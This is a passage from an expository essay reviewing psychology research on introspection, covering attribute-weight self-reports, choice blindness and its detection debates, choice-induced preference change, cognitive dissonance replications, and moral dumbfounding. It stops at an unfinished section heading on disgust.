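In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues looked at individuals instead of group averages. Of the 1,144 Americans in their five main studies, 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen. Each person in the first group made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for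 one of the films they had chosen.

The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said what method they had used. The researchers compared these answers with the weights and method that best explained each person's 100 choices.

The standard model of such choices gives each option a value by multiplying each attribute's score by its weight and adding up the results:

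value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Here *x* is the option's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. People often simplify this by considering only one attribute, treating all the attributes they care about as equally important, or noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much.

For example, suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.4 and quiet 0.2. Home A scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 on these, and Home B scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4.

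| Method | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 0.94 | 0.88 | A |
| Size only | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| All three attributes equally important | 2.0 | 1.6 | A |
| Weighted, but counting only which home is better on each | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |

One choice cannot distinguish all these methods, but 100 varied choices usually give a good indication of which one a person used. Only about 40 per cent of participants used full weighting. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, which probably led them to misjudge how well people understood their own choices.

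| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The others also knew well how much weight they gave each attribute, as the second row shows. People described their method less well. Most got at least part of it wrong, but guessing would have been right only one time in six.

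Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. They were much closer on method, predicting that 36 per cent of people would get it right.

Some participants described their choices almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Reasoning ability, attention and experience with such choices did not reliably explain the difference. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate.

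### The observer control

These people could have been accurate without introspecting. They might have noticed that they kept picking the larger home and inferred that size mattered to them, as Bem and Carruthers would expect. Or they might have relied on common knowledge about what people want in a home, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one of the choosers. The observer saw all of the chooser's choices and tried to report the weights and method behind them, earning more money for more accurate answers. The choosers received no such bonus. An observer could draw the same inferences from the choices and had much the same common knowledge, but could not introspect on the chooser's behalf. If the observers had been as accurate as the choosers, introspection would not have been needed to explain the choosers' accuracy.

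Observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. The observers' average correlation with the fitted weights was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the choosers, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. The choosers were also somewhat better at identifying the method they had used. This was a harder test than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the outsiders in that study saw only a summary of the details and none of the ratings.

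The observers still did fairly well, so people could have worked out part of their answers from their choices. The rest may have come from what they already knew about themselves rather than from introspection. A woman who has always hated small flats can predict that size will matter to her, but an observer doesn't know this. Morris and colleagues thought such knowledge was unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not describe their choices more accurately, and observers did no better when they resembled the other person in age, race and other characteristics.

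Morris and colleagues asked people for their weights only after they had chosen. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking before the choice as well. If the earlier answers were just as accurate, people could have given the later ones without having observed how they chose.

### Motives and schools

In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about motives. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. The two were strongly correlated, and people again knew their own motives better than observers did.

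Carlson and colleagues also changed some people's preferences about how to treat others, and found that their reports changed to match. This makes it less likely that people were relying on a fixed idea of themselves, since that idea would have been out of date after the change. But people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to benefit others. Anna may therefore be a better judge of how much she minds commuting than of whether she turned the job down out of loyalty to her current colleagues.

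Other researchers have found less self-knowledge. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people make 14 choices among imaginary high schools that differed in graduation rates, test results and other attributes. In the first study, the weights people said they gave these attributes had an average correlation of 0.52 with the weights fitted to their choices. The average was 0.54 among parents of teenagers, who might have been expected to know better what they wanted. Across the studies, between 16 and 21 per cent of choices would have been different if people had followed their stated weights.

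Part of the disagreement with Morris and colleagues comes from how the researchers calculated the correlations. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which attributes had mattered more to them. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether the people who reported giving it more weight than others had actually given it more. Two parents could both know that they cared more about graduation rates than about test results, but be wrong about which of them cared more about graduation rates.

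Fourteen choices also give a rougher estimate of someone's weights than 100 do. To allow for this, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly by the weights they stated. Even for these simulated people, the average correlation in the first study was only about 0.79. The real participants' 0.52 was clearly lower, but compared with 0.79 it means that they knew a good deal about what had influenced them.

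### What people notice and what they miss

These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's if people know how much weight they gave to the things they were considering but often miss other influences. Morris and colleagues asked only about nine attributes that they had listed. Nisbett and Wilson's participants missed the influence of the position of some stockings, words learned for another task and a teacher's manner, none of which is a good reason for the judgement it affected.

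The same person could do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose one of Morris and colleagues' participants tended to pick whichever home appeared on the left. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so this habit would have made her choices less consistent without favouring any attribute. She could have reported all nine weights accurately without knowing that she preferred the left.

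Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially bad at noticing the effects of order, context, tone of voice, posture, and things that did not happen. Anna's interviewer was polite, but the way he spoke or an answer he did not give may have made her uneasy. They also expected explanations to become more conventional over time as people forget the details, so Anna would be even more likely to blame the commute a year later.

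People probably also fail to notice the influence of mood and wording, though the evidence is thinner. Nobody who watched the sad or disgusting film clips guessed what the experiment was about, but they may still have noticed that the clips affected them. People usually see only one version of the wording, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Morris and colleagues did not study emotionally charged choices. Their participants chose imaginary homes and film trailers, and had no reason to be afraid, angry or craving a cigarette. Cash and Oppenheimer did not test emotional reactions to schools either. They suggest that a parent might be able to tell that a school feels right, but not which of its features make it feel that way.

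An emotion might also change the weights. If Anna's unease made the commute count twice as much as usual, she could accurately report that it had counted heavily without knowing that it would have counted less on a calmer day. Experimenters could test this by frightening some people before the choices between homes, then asking them what weights they had used and whether anything besides the homes had affected them. Carlson and colleagues' results suggest that people would answer the first question fairly well.

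## Do people defend choices they did not make?

In the experiments with stockings and rented homes, the researchers had to estimate what had caused a choice before they could judge whether someone had explained it correctly. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by tricking people into explaining why they had chosen a face they had just turned down, so the explanations could not be reports of why they chose it.

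### The card trick

In the experiment reported in *Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), the experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used hidden duplicate cards to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

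Participants objected to 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces objected to only 27 per cent. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, explained the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. When every sign of detection is counted, including doubtful ones, participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. The Lund group called this effect *choice blindness*. People fail to report that the outcome they are shown is not the option they chose, and they often defend that outcome.

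The researchers then compared what people said after swaps with what they said about faces they really had chosen. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in how emotional, detailed or certain they were, and the two sets were about equally long. But people questioned their own choice slightly more often after a swap, as when one man asked why he had picked someone who looked so masculine.

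About 13 per cent of the explanations after unnoticed swaps mentioned something that only the substituted face had. One man said he liked earrings, which only the woman he had rejected was wearing. Another 11 per cent fitted only the original choice, such as when someone looking at a solemn face said the woman was smiling. The rest, such as "a nice shape of the face", did not clearly refer to one face or the other.

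About one explanation in eight was among the clearest cases of invention, and nearly as many described the face the person had actually picked. Johansson and his co-authors suggested that invention might be the norm, since the two sets of explanations were so alike. But a woman who likes dark hair could give that as her reason with equal confidence whether or not she had chosen the face, and be right only when she had. The comparison shows only that a listener cannot tell the two kinds of explanation apart by how they sound.

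### Jam, morals and votes

In a later experiment, supermarket shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and chose one. The experimenters then gave them the other one to sample as if it were their choice. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and many missed even the swap between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

People sometimes accept the reverse of their own moral opinions. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) discusses a 2012 study in which participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements. The experimenters secretly reversed two of the statements, left the ratings as they were, and asked participants to explain their views. Participants immediately corrected about a third of the reversals for general principles and nearly half for current issues. Overall, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Strong opinions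 gave only partial protection, since people missed 31 per cent of the reversals even when their rating was at the very end of the scale.

Before a Swedish general election, the Lund group altered voters' answers to a survey about issues that divided the left and right. Voters corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers, and some then changed which side they meant to vote for. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people corrected about half of their altered political answers. A week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger if they had given arguments for those answers.

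In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of answers written by an AI system and reported only 9 per cent of 200 swaps, an even lower rate. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Yet 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of them described the trick afterwards even though they had not objected to any swap.

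### Noticing without saying so

People who notice a swap may keep quiet about it. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this possibility in 2006, and Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied the same year in *Reply to commentary by Moore and Haggard*. The Lund group thought it unlikely because people seemed so surprised when they learned of the trick. In early computer versions of the experiment, 85 per cent of those who had reported no swaps said they would notice one if someone tried it, which would be an odd thing to say if they had just noticed several.

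Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the possibility more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought judges had rated as more beautiful. In eight of the 30 rounds, the computer then showed the photograph they had rejected for five seconds before asking them to explain their choice. At the end, the experimenters revealed the trick, showed participants all the pairs, and asked them to pick out the ones where the photographs had been swapped. A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as several earlier studies had.

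| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Reported swaps that they picked out afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Other pairs that they picked out by mistake | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With colour photographs, people had evidently noticed most of the swaps they did not mention. Ten of the 41 participants never objected during the experiment. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they were shown. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, saying things such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but then gave reasons for the picture on the screen. Confabulation has to be sincere, so people who knowingly went along with a mistake were not confabulating.

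The participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, whether or not they reported the swap. Pupils widen with surprise, so Grassi and colleagues took this as further evidence that people had noticed. They concluded that people with apparent choice blindness detect the swaps but are reluctant to report them.

The second experiment gives this conclusion much less support. People later identified only 29 per cent of the face swaps they had not reported. There is no direct evidence that they noticed the other 71 per cent, but they may have, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so this is a poor test of what people noticed earlier.

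A rough correction is possible. Suppose people pick out swaps they noticed silently as often as swaps they reported, and pick out swaps they missed as often as pairs with no swap. Then

share of unreported swaps noticed = (unreported picked out − mistakes) / (reported picked out − mistakes)

For colour photographs this is (83.3 − 3.3) / (86.5 − 3.3), or 96 per cent. For faces it is (29.4 − 8.7) / (52.7 − 8.7), or 47 per cent. The figure for faces is probably too low, because saying something aloud makes it easier to remember. It is also based on only 68 unreported swaps. Still, it suggests that people silently notice many face swaps and may miss many others.

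The pupil measurements do not settle whether people noticed the swaps. In the face experiment, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor picked out later. Those people may have noticed and forgotten, or their brains may have registered something unexpected without their being aware of it. The two sides also disagree about an earlier eye-tracking study from Lund. According to Grassi and colleagues, it too found wider pupils after unreported swaps. In a Lund thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) reports very little difference between those swaps and ordinary trials, and treats this as evidence that people had not noticed.

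Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks. A participant who watches a card slide across the table has good reason to believe it is the one she pointed to, so she may doubt her memory rather than the card. The Lund group does not appear to have published a reply to the 2025 paper.

### Telling people to look

Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, found that people still miss swaps when asked to report them. This suggests that people do not stay silent only because they are polite or think the swaps are part of the experiment. Vogel's thesis gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Two hundred people chose between faces online and could press a button to say that they preferred the other face. Those with ordinary instructions missed 58 per cent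 of the swaps, while those told to look for swaps missed 24 per cent. In both groups, people who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the substituted face when they saw the pair again.

Reluctance to object does not easily explain the remaining 24 per cent, since the participants' task was now to report swaps. Some may have been careless, or may have decided that they did prefer the face on the screen. The fall from 58 per cent is harder to interpret, because the instructions probably made people both more attentive and more willing to object.

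Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people object to a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computerised version of the task with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44 per cent of participants who had seen the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11 per cent who had seen the competent one and 13 per cent who had seen no error. By the final swap, the groups no longer differed reliably.

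In the second experiment, students in the waiting room heard either unflattering or flattering gossip about the laboratory. A quarter of those who heard unflattering gossip reported the first swap, and none of those who heard flattering gossip did. An online experiment with 442 people found a smaller effect in the same direction. Again, both effects soon faded.

Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a faint feeling that something is wrong, and that they speak up only if the feeling is strong enough. A weaker feeling is enough, on this account, if the experimenter seems unreliable. As the account predicts, people in the second and third experiments who distrusted the experimenters also objected slightly more often when there had been no swap. The account would also explain why researchers have trouble sorting participants into those who noticed and those who did not. A participant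 might think "that's odd", assume she pressed the wrong key, and carry on.

### Mistaken about the choice, or a changed mind?

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett distinguish two interpretations of cases in which people do not notice a swap. In one of their examples, Helena chooses a blue dress over a grey one, but the shop assistant packs the grey one by mistake. At home she finds the grey dress, assumes it is the one she chose, and tells her flatmate that she chose it because it is more elegant.

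On the *choice-error* reading, Helena still prefers the blue dress and is wrong about both what she chose and what she likes. On the *choice-change* reading, believing that she chose the grey dress has made her prefer it, so she would take it if she went back to the shop. She is right about what she likes now but does not realise that the preference is new.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour the second reading in at least some cases, especially for moral and political opinions. They think researchers should believe people who sincerely state a preference unless there is good reason not to, and that a different answer a few minutes earlier is not a good enough reason. The later choices of faces and shifts in political attitudes also fit this reading. But people might repeat a choice because they wrongly remember making it, without liking the option any better. In an early computer experiment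 that Johansson reports, people correctly remembered their original choice in 92 per cent of ordinary rounds, but in only 33 per cent of rounds with an unnoticed swap.

Another experiment in Vogel's thesis suggests that people work out what they chose partly from what they see themselves do. Eighty people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. In some rounds, the computer forced the cursor to the other face but then displayed the one they had wanted. In those rounds, people rejected their own choice as the wrong face 59 per cent of the time, with high confidence, and were much less likely to choose it later.

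Helena chose the blue dress, so when she says of the other dress, "I chose it because it is more elegant", her account of the choice is false, even if her preference has since changed and she is describing her current tastes accurately.

### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

People who appear to have missed a swap show that someone can sincerely invent a specific reason and state it as confidently as a true one. Anna's certainty is therefore weak evidence that the commute led her to decline the job. Unlike the people who missed a swap, though, she knows what she chose, and her friend doubts only her explanation. She is more like the stocking shoppers in that respect, since they knew which pair they had picked.

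People who explain a swapped choice also have to account for false evidence about what they chose. In ordinary rounds, they may remember their real reasons, and the experimenters have no independent record of what caused those choices. In another of Vogel's experiments, 57 people silently explained their choices in a brain scanner. Regions associated with thinking about other people's minds were more active after unreported swaps than after ordinary choices. Vogel takes this as support for the idea, shared by Carruthers, that people explain themselves much as they explain others. But the same result shows a difference between explaining a swapped choice and explaining an ordinary one. Vogel's interpretation also relies on reverse inference, which means inferring what people were thinking from which brain regions were active. Anyone who had silently noticed a swap may have been working out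 what to say.

Most of these choices were also unimportant. Children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85 per cent of swaps, according to a study that Grassi and colleagues cite. Anna would very likely notice if the company thanked her for accepting.

None of these experiments varied how people felt while they were choosing. The pupil measurements came afterwards, when people saw the wrong picture, and the ratings of emotion covered only how they talked about the faces. The card trick would have worked the same way whether a participant picked a face because of a sudden liking or after comparing every feature.

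## Do choices and moral verdicts produce their own reasons?

Suppose Anna minded a forty-minute journey only slightly when she declined the job, but minds it a lot now. If declining caused the change, her choice produced part of its own justification. Since the 1950s, psychologists have looked for such changes by having people choose or argue for something and then measuring what they think of it. Others have asked whether people's reasons for their moral verdicts arise in the same way.

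### Two theories of why attitudes follow acts

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel discomfort when their acts and attitudes conflict. They can't undo the act, so they often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this by having students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students paid $1 to say this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students paid $20 did. Festinger thought that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 felt uncomfortable and decided that the tasks hadn't been so dull.

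Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory* explains the same result without assuming any discomfort. An observer who hears a student praise a task for $1 will suppose he means it, but not if the student was paid $20. Bem thought the students made the same inference about themselves. Festinger would expect Anna to feel bad about giving up a decent salary and to dwell on the journey until she felt better. Bem would expect her to notice that she had declined and conclude that she must dislike long journeys.

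To separate the theories, researchers have to test whether discomfort plays a part. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a dummy pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Students who believed the pill would make them tense did not change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This favours Festinger's theory, since Bem's involves no discomfort that students could blame on the pill. But each condition had only about ten students.

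### The free-choice method and its flaw

In 1956 Jack Brehm introduced what became the standard way to study how choices affect preferences. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers add the two movements together and call the total the *spread*:

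spread = (rise in the chosen item's rating) + (fall in the rejected item's rating)

For fifty years psychologists took a positive spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the method can produce a positive spread even when nobody's preferences change. Their argument assumes only that people's preferences influence both their ratings and their choices, and that the ratings are somewhat inaccurate.

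For example, suppose Priya's true liking is 7 out of 10 for poster A and 6 for poster B, and never changes. Each time she rates a poster, her rating is equally likely to be exactly right, one point too high or one point too low. At first she underrates A and gives both posters a 6. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose. Because she likes A more, she picks it with probability 0.8. When she rates the posters again later, she gives A a 7 and B a 6 on average.

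If she chose A, the chosen poster has gone from level to one point ahead, so the spread is 1. If she chose B, the chosen poster is now one point behind, and the spread is −1. On average it is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The experimenter would conclude that choosing had moved Priya's liking for the two posters 0.6 points apart, although she likes both as much as before. Her choice only reflected a preference she already had, which her first ratings didn't show.

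The same mistake can occur without a second rating. In one study, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they seemed to like equally, and then between the one they had rejected and the third. In the second choice, they took the rejected sticker only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made the children like it less. But if A is the chosen sticker, B the rejected one and C the third, a child who prefers A to B must rank them A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and C comes ahead of B in two of these. If the three orders are equally likely, children whose tastes never changed would take B only a third of the time.

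Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the spread is always positive under their assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi found in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that this is wrong in general. When the two items have different starting ratings, people with fixed preferences can produce a spread of zero or even a negative one. The result does hold when the starting ratings are equal, as Priya's were. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still think researchers should abandon the method, but they argue that decades of positive results are hard to attribute to an error that need not always go in the same direction.

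### Designs that avoid the flaw

A simple remedy is to have some people rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice cannot have affected either rating, so any spread they show must come from the flaw. Chen and Risen did this with students who ranked 15 art prints and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth.

| | Spread when students chose before the second ranking | Spread when they chose after it |
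|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ reliably, so the flaw could account for the whole effect. In the second, students knew they would receive the print they chose, which should have made the choice matter more. The difference between the groups was larger, but only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

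Another remedy is to ensure that the choice reveals nothing about what people like. Sharot (2010) did this in the holiday study whose tiny effect Dahl and Waltzer criticised. Participants thought they were picking between two destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but the screen showed meaningless strings of letters. Ratings rose for the destinations people believed they had picked, but not for those a computer had picked for them. The card trick with faces avoids the flaw similarly, because the experimenter decides which face the participant appears to have chosen.

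*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment, published in 2010, in which Izuma and colleagues used the choose-last control while scanning people's brains. The spread was larger when people made their choices after the first rating and before the second, and activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, changed in much the same pattern. But both this result and Sharot's were significant only on one-tailed tests. When Izuma and Murayama combined the four methodologically sound experiments then available, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis, which did not correct for the flaw, had put it at 0.61.

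The latest meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), is more favourable. It combined 43 studies designed to avoid the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). There was no sign that publication bias explained the effect.

So choosing probably does change how much people like things, but by less than psychologists once thought, and perhaps not for every kind of option. *Does choice change preferences*, a large preregistered experiment with lotteries that paid real money, found no effect of choosing alone on people's preferences, possibly because people can calculate what a lottery is worth but have to decide how much they like something such as a poster.

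The effect could also arise without discomfort. Lee and Holyoak (2023) attribute it to people working out what the options are worth to them while they decide. This fits the experiment in which students came to care more about commuting while they were still only leaning towards a job. If they are right, part of the change comes before the choice, so calling that part a justification after the fact is misleading.

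### Do people have to remember choosing?

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*, reported that patients with amnesia changed their preferences after a choice as much as healthy people did. They concluded that people can change their preferences to justify a choice, or infer them from it, without remembering what they chose, and proposed that the process could be largely automatic. But they used Brehm's original method, which can produce a spread even in a person with fixed preferences and no memory at all.

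Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with the choose-last control and 12 patients who had memory problems from early degenerative disease. Like the earlier patients, these patients showed a large spread when they chose after the first rating and before the second. But for pairs whose outcome they had forgotten, the spread was just as large when they chose after both ratings. In both patients and healthy people, choosing before the second rating increased the spread only for choices they remembered.

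This undermines the older claim, though it doesn't quite prove that memory is necessary. The patients remembered about 27 per cent of their choices, and guessing would have given 25 per cent, so some of the "remembered" choices were probably lucky guesses. The result held when the researchers counted only choices that patients also said they remembered. However, the researchers didn't assign people to remember some choices and forget others. People may best remember the choices they thought about most, and those choices may also be the ones that change their preferences.

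Chammat and colleagues think the change happens when people are asked to rate the item again and recall whether they chose it. This explanation is closer to Bem's theory than to Festinger's. On their account, Anna's dislike of long journeys would grow when she thought back to her refusal, such as when her friend asked about it.

Choices can also change what people remember about the options, which gives them reasons that a higher rating alone does not. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which people chose between options with many features and later had to say which option each feature belonged to. Someone who chose a house with a leaking roof over one with a fine view might remember the house she chose as having the view. In several studies this bias appeared when people had chosen for themselves, but not when experimenters had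 assigned them an option. It also followed the choice people believed they had made, even when they were mistaken, so at least part of the distortion must arise after the choice.

There is good evidence for this kind of mix-up. Anna, for example, might wrongly recall that the new job, not her old one, involved changing trains. She would then sincerely give a reason that had not existed when she decided. Lind and colleagues found much weaker support for the idea that people distort figures, invent features or selectively forget the drawbacks of what they chose.

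### Arguing against one's own opinion

Festinger's followers came to rely on a method called *induced compliance*, in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and simply tells others to write. The usual version of the theory predicts that students who feel free will change their minds more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

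In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran by far the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment with ten people per condition, which had found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees, supposedly for a university committee. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

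| Average rating | Free to refuse, argued for higher fees | Told to argue for higher fees | Free to refuse, wrote on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for higher fees afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

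Students who were free to refuse felt freer, but they changed their minds no more than those who were told to write (d = −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Arguing for higher fees made students less hostile to them than writing about something else did (d = 0.26). The difference was about half a point on a nine-point scale, and most students remained firmly opposed. About half of the total shift since the earlier survey also occurred among students who never argued for higher fees.

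Vaidis and colleagues note that Festinger's original theory predicts the half-point difference, since the theory required only that acts and attitudes conflict. Students who argued against their own view also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. But if discomfort drives the change, the students who felt it most should have changed most, and they were instead the least favourable to higher fees. Strong opponents may have hated writing the essay and kept their opinion.

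A more ordinary explanation is that students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them persuasive. If so, they have changed their minds for reasons, even though an experimenter made them look for those reasons.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied to several critics in *When Replication Fails*. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones had pointed out that students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt responsible for their essays too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had found even higher ratings in this condition and were still presented as support for the theory. Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for higher fees, those who felt freer were also more in favour of raising them. Sleegers and colleagues answered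 that this is only a correlation, since someone who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while arguing for them and be less willing to change their mind.

They accept that consent forms now emphasise freedom more than before, which could have weakened the contrast between the groups. They also accept that one failed replication does not refute the whole theory. But their list of about a hundred earlier studies does little to restore confidence in this method. None of those studies was preregistered or averaged more than 70 people per condition, and most had fewer than 25.

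### When prophecy failed

Much of the theory's fame comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group in the American Midwest. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, committed members believed more strongly and began seeking converts.

The historian Thomas Kelly challenged this account in 2025, using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed, and that most members soon gave up their belief. The researchers who had secretly joined the group also influenced events, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority. Martin herself kept her faith and claimed for decades to receive messages from other worlds. But the case is poor evidence for a general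 law, because observers had helped to steer the group and it largely disbanded.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, adds that cults do not usually survive failed prophecies, that harsh initiations do not predict closer bonds in student fraternities, and that conscription does not lead people to justify their service as the theory would suggest. The conscripts are the weakest example, because they had no choice about serving and the usual version of the theory predicts little change in such cases.

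### Verdicts without reasons

In Haidt's social intuitionist model, reasons usually follow the moral verdict. His best-known evidence for it is a study of moral dumbfounding, which he wrote up with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy in 2000 but never published in a journal. They interviewed about 30 students. In one story used in the interviews, an adult brother and sister sleep together once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, enjoy it and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a laboratory eats a piece of a human body that was about to be incinerated.

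Most students condemned both acts. The interviewer then argued against each reason they gave, for example by pointing to the contraception when a student mentioned birth defects. Students often dropped one reason after another, then said they couldn't explain why the act was wrong but still knew that it was. They defended their answers much better on a standard dilemma about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife.

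If people keep a verdict after giving up every reason they gave for it, those reasons were probably not why they held it. But they may have had another reason that the interviewer never rebutted. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson has argued that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship, and that a reckless act isn't excused because it turned out well, just as playing Russian roulette is wrong even for someone who survives.

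Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman tested this objection in 2015. Many participants did not believe the siblings' act was harmless, despite what the story said. Others held that incest is wrong in itself, a reason that facts about contraception don't rebut. Once the researchers set aside everyone who endorsed either reason, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since found dumbfounding too, though less than Haidt's account suggests. In interviews published in 2017, participants admitted they had no reasons in 17 per cent of cases and resorted to statements such as "it's just wrong" in another 9 per cent. When people answered on a computer and could select a statement that they had no reason, 16 to 20 per cent did.

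In 2020 McHugh and colleagues argued that Royzman's test credited people with reasons too easily, because a person who ticks "it could cause harm" on a list may be picking up a reason the researcher has just supplied. They first asked participants to explain their verdict in their own words, then checked whether participants applied the same principle elsewhere, for example to other activities that might cause harm. Few people stated the harm principle, endorsed it *and* applied it consistently. When the researchers excluded only those who passed these stricter tests, they found dumbfounding again.

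This standard may be too strict. People can act on a reason without having worked out everything it implies, and someone can worry about harm to a family without objecting to boxing. The two groups of researchers largely agree about what participants say, but disagree about how much a person must say before a reason counts as theirs. By either standard, most people who condemn the siblings can offer some reason. The studies show that some people hold verdicts they can't defend, but they don't show that people who give reasons have made them up.

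### Does disgust make people more severe?

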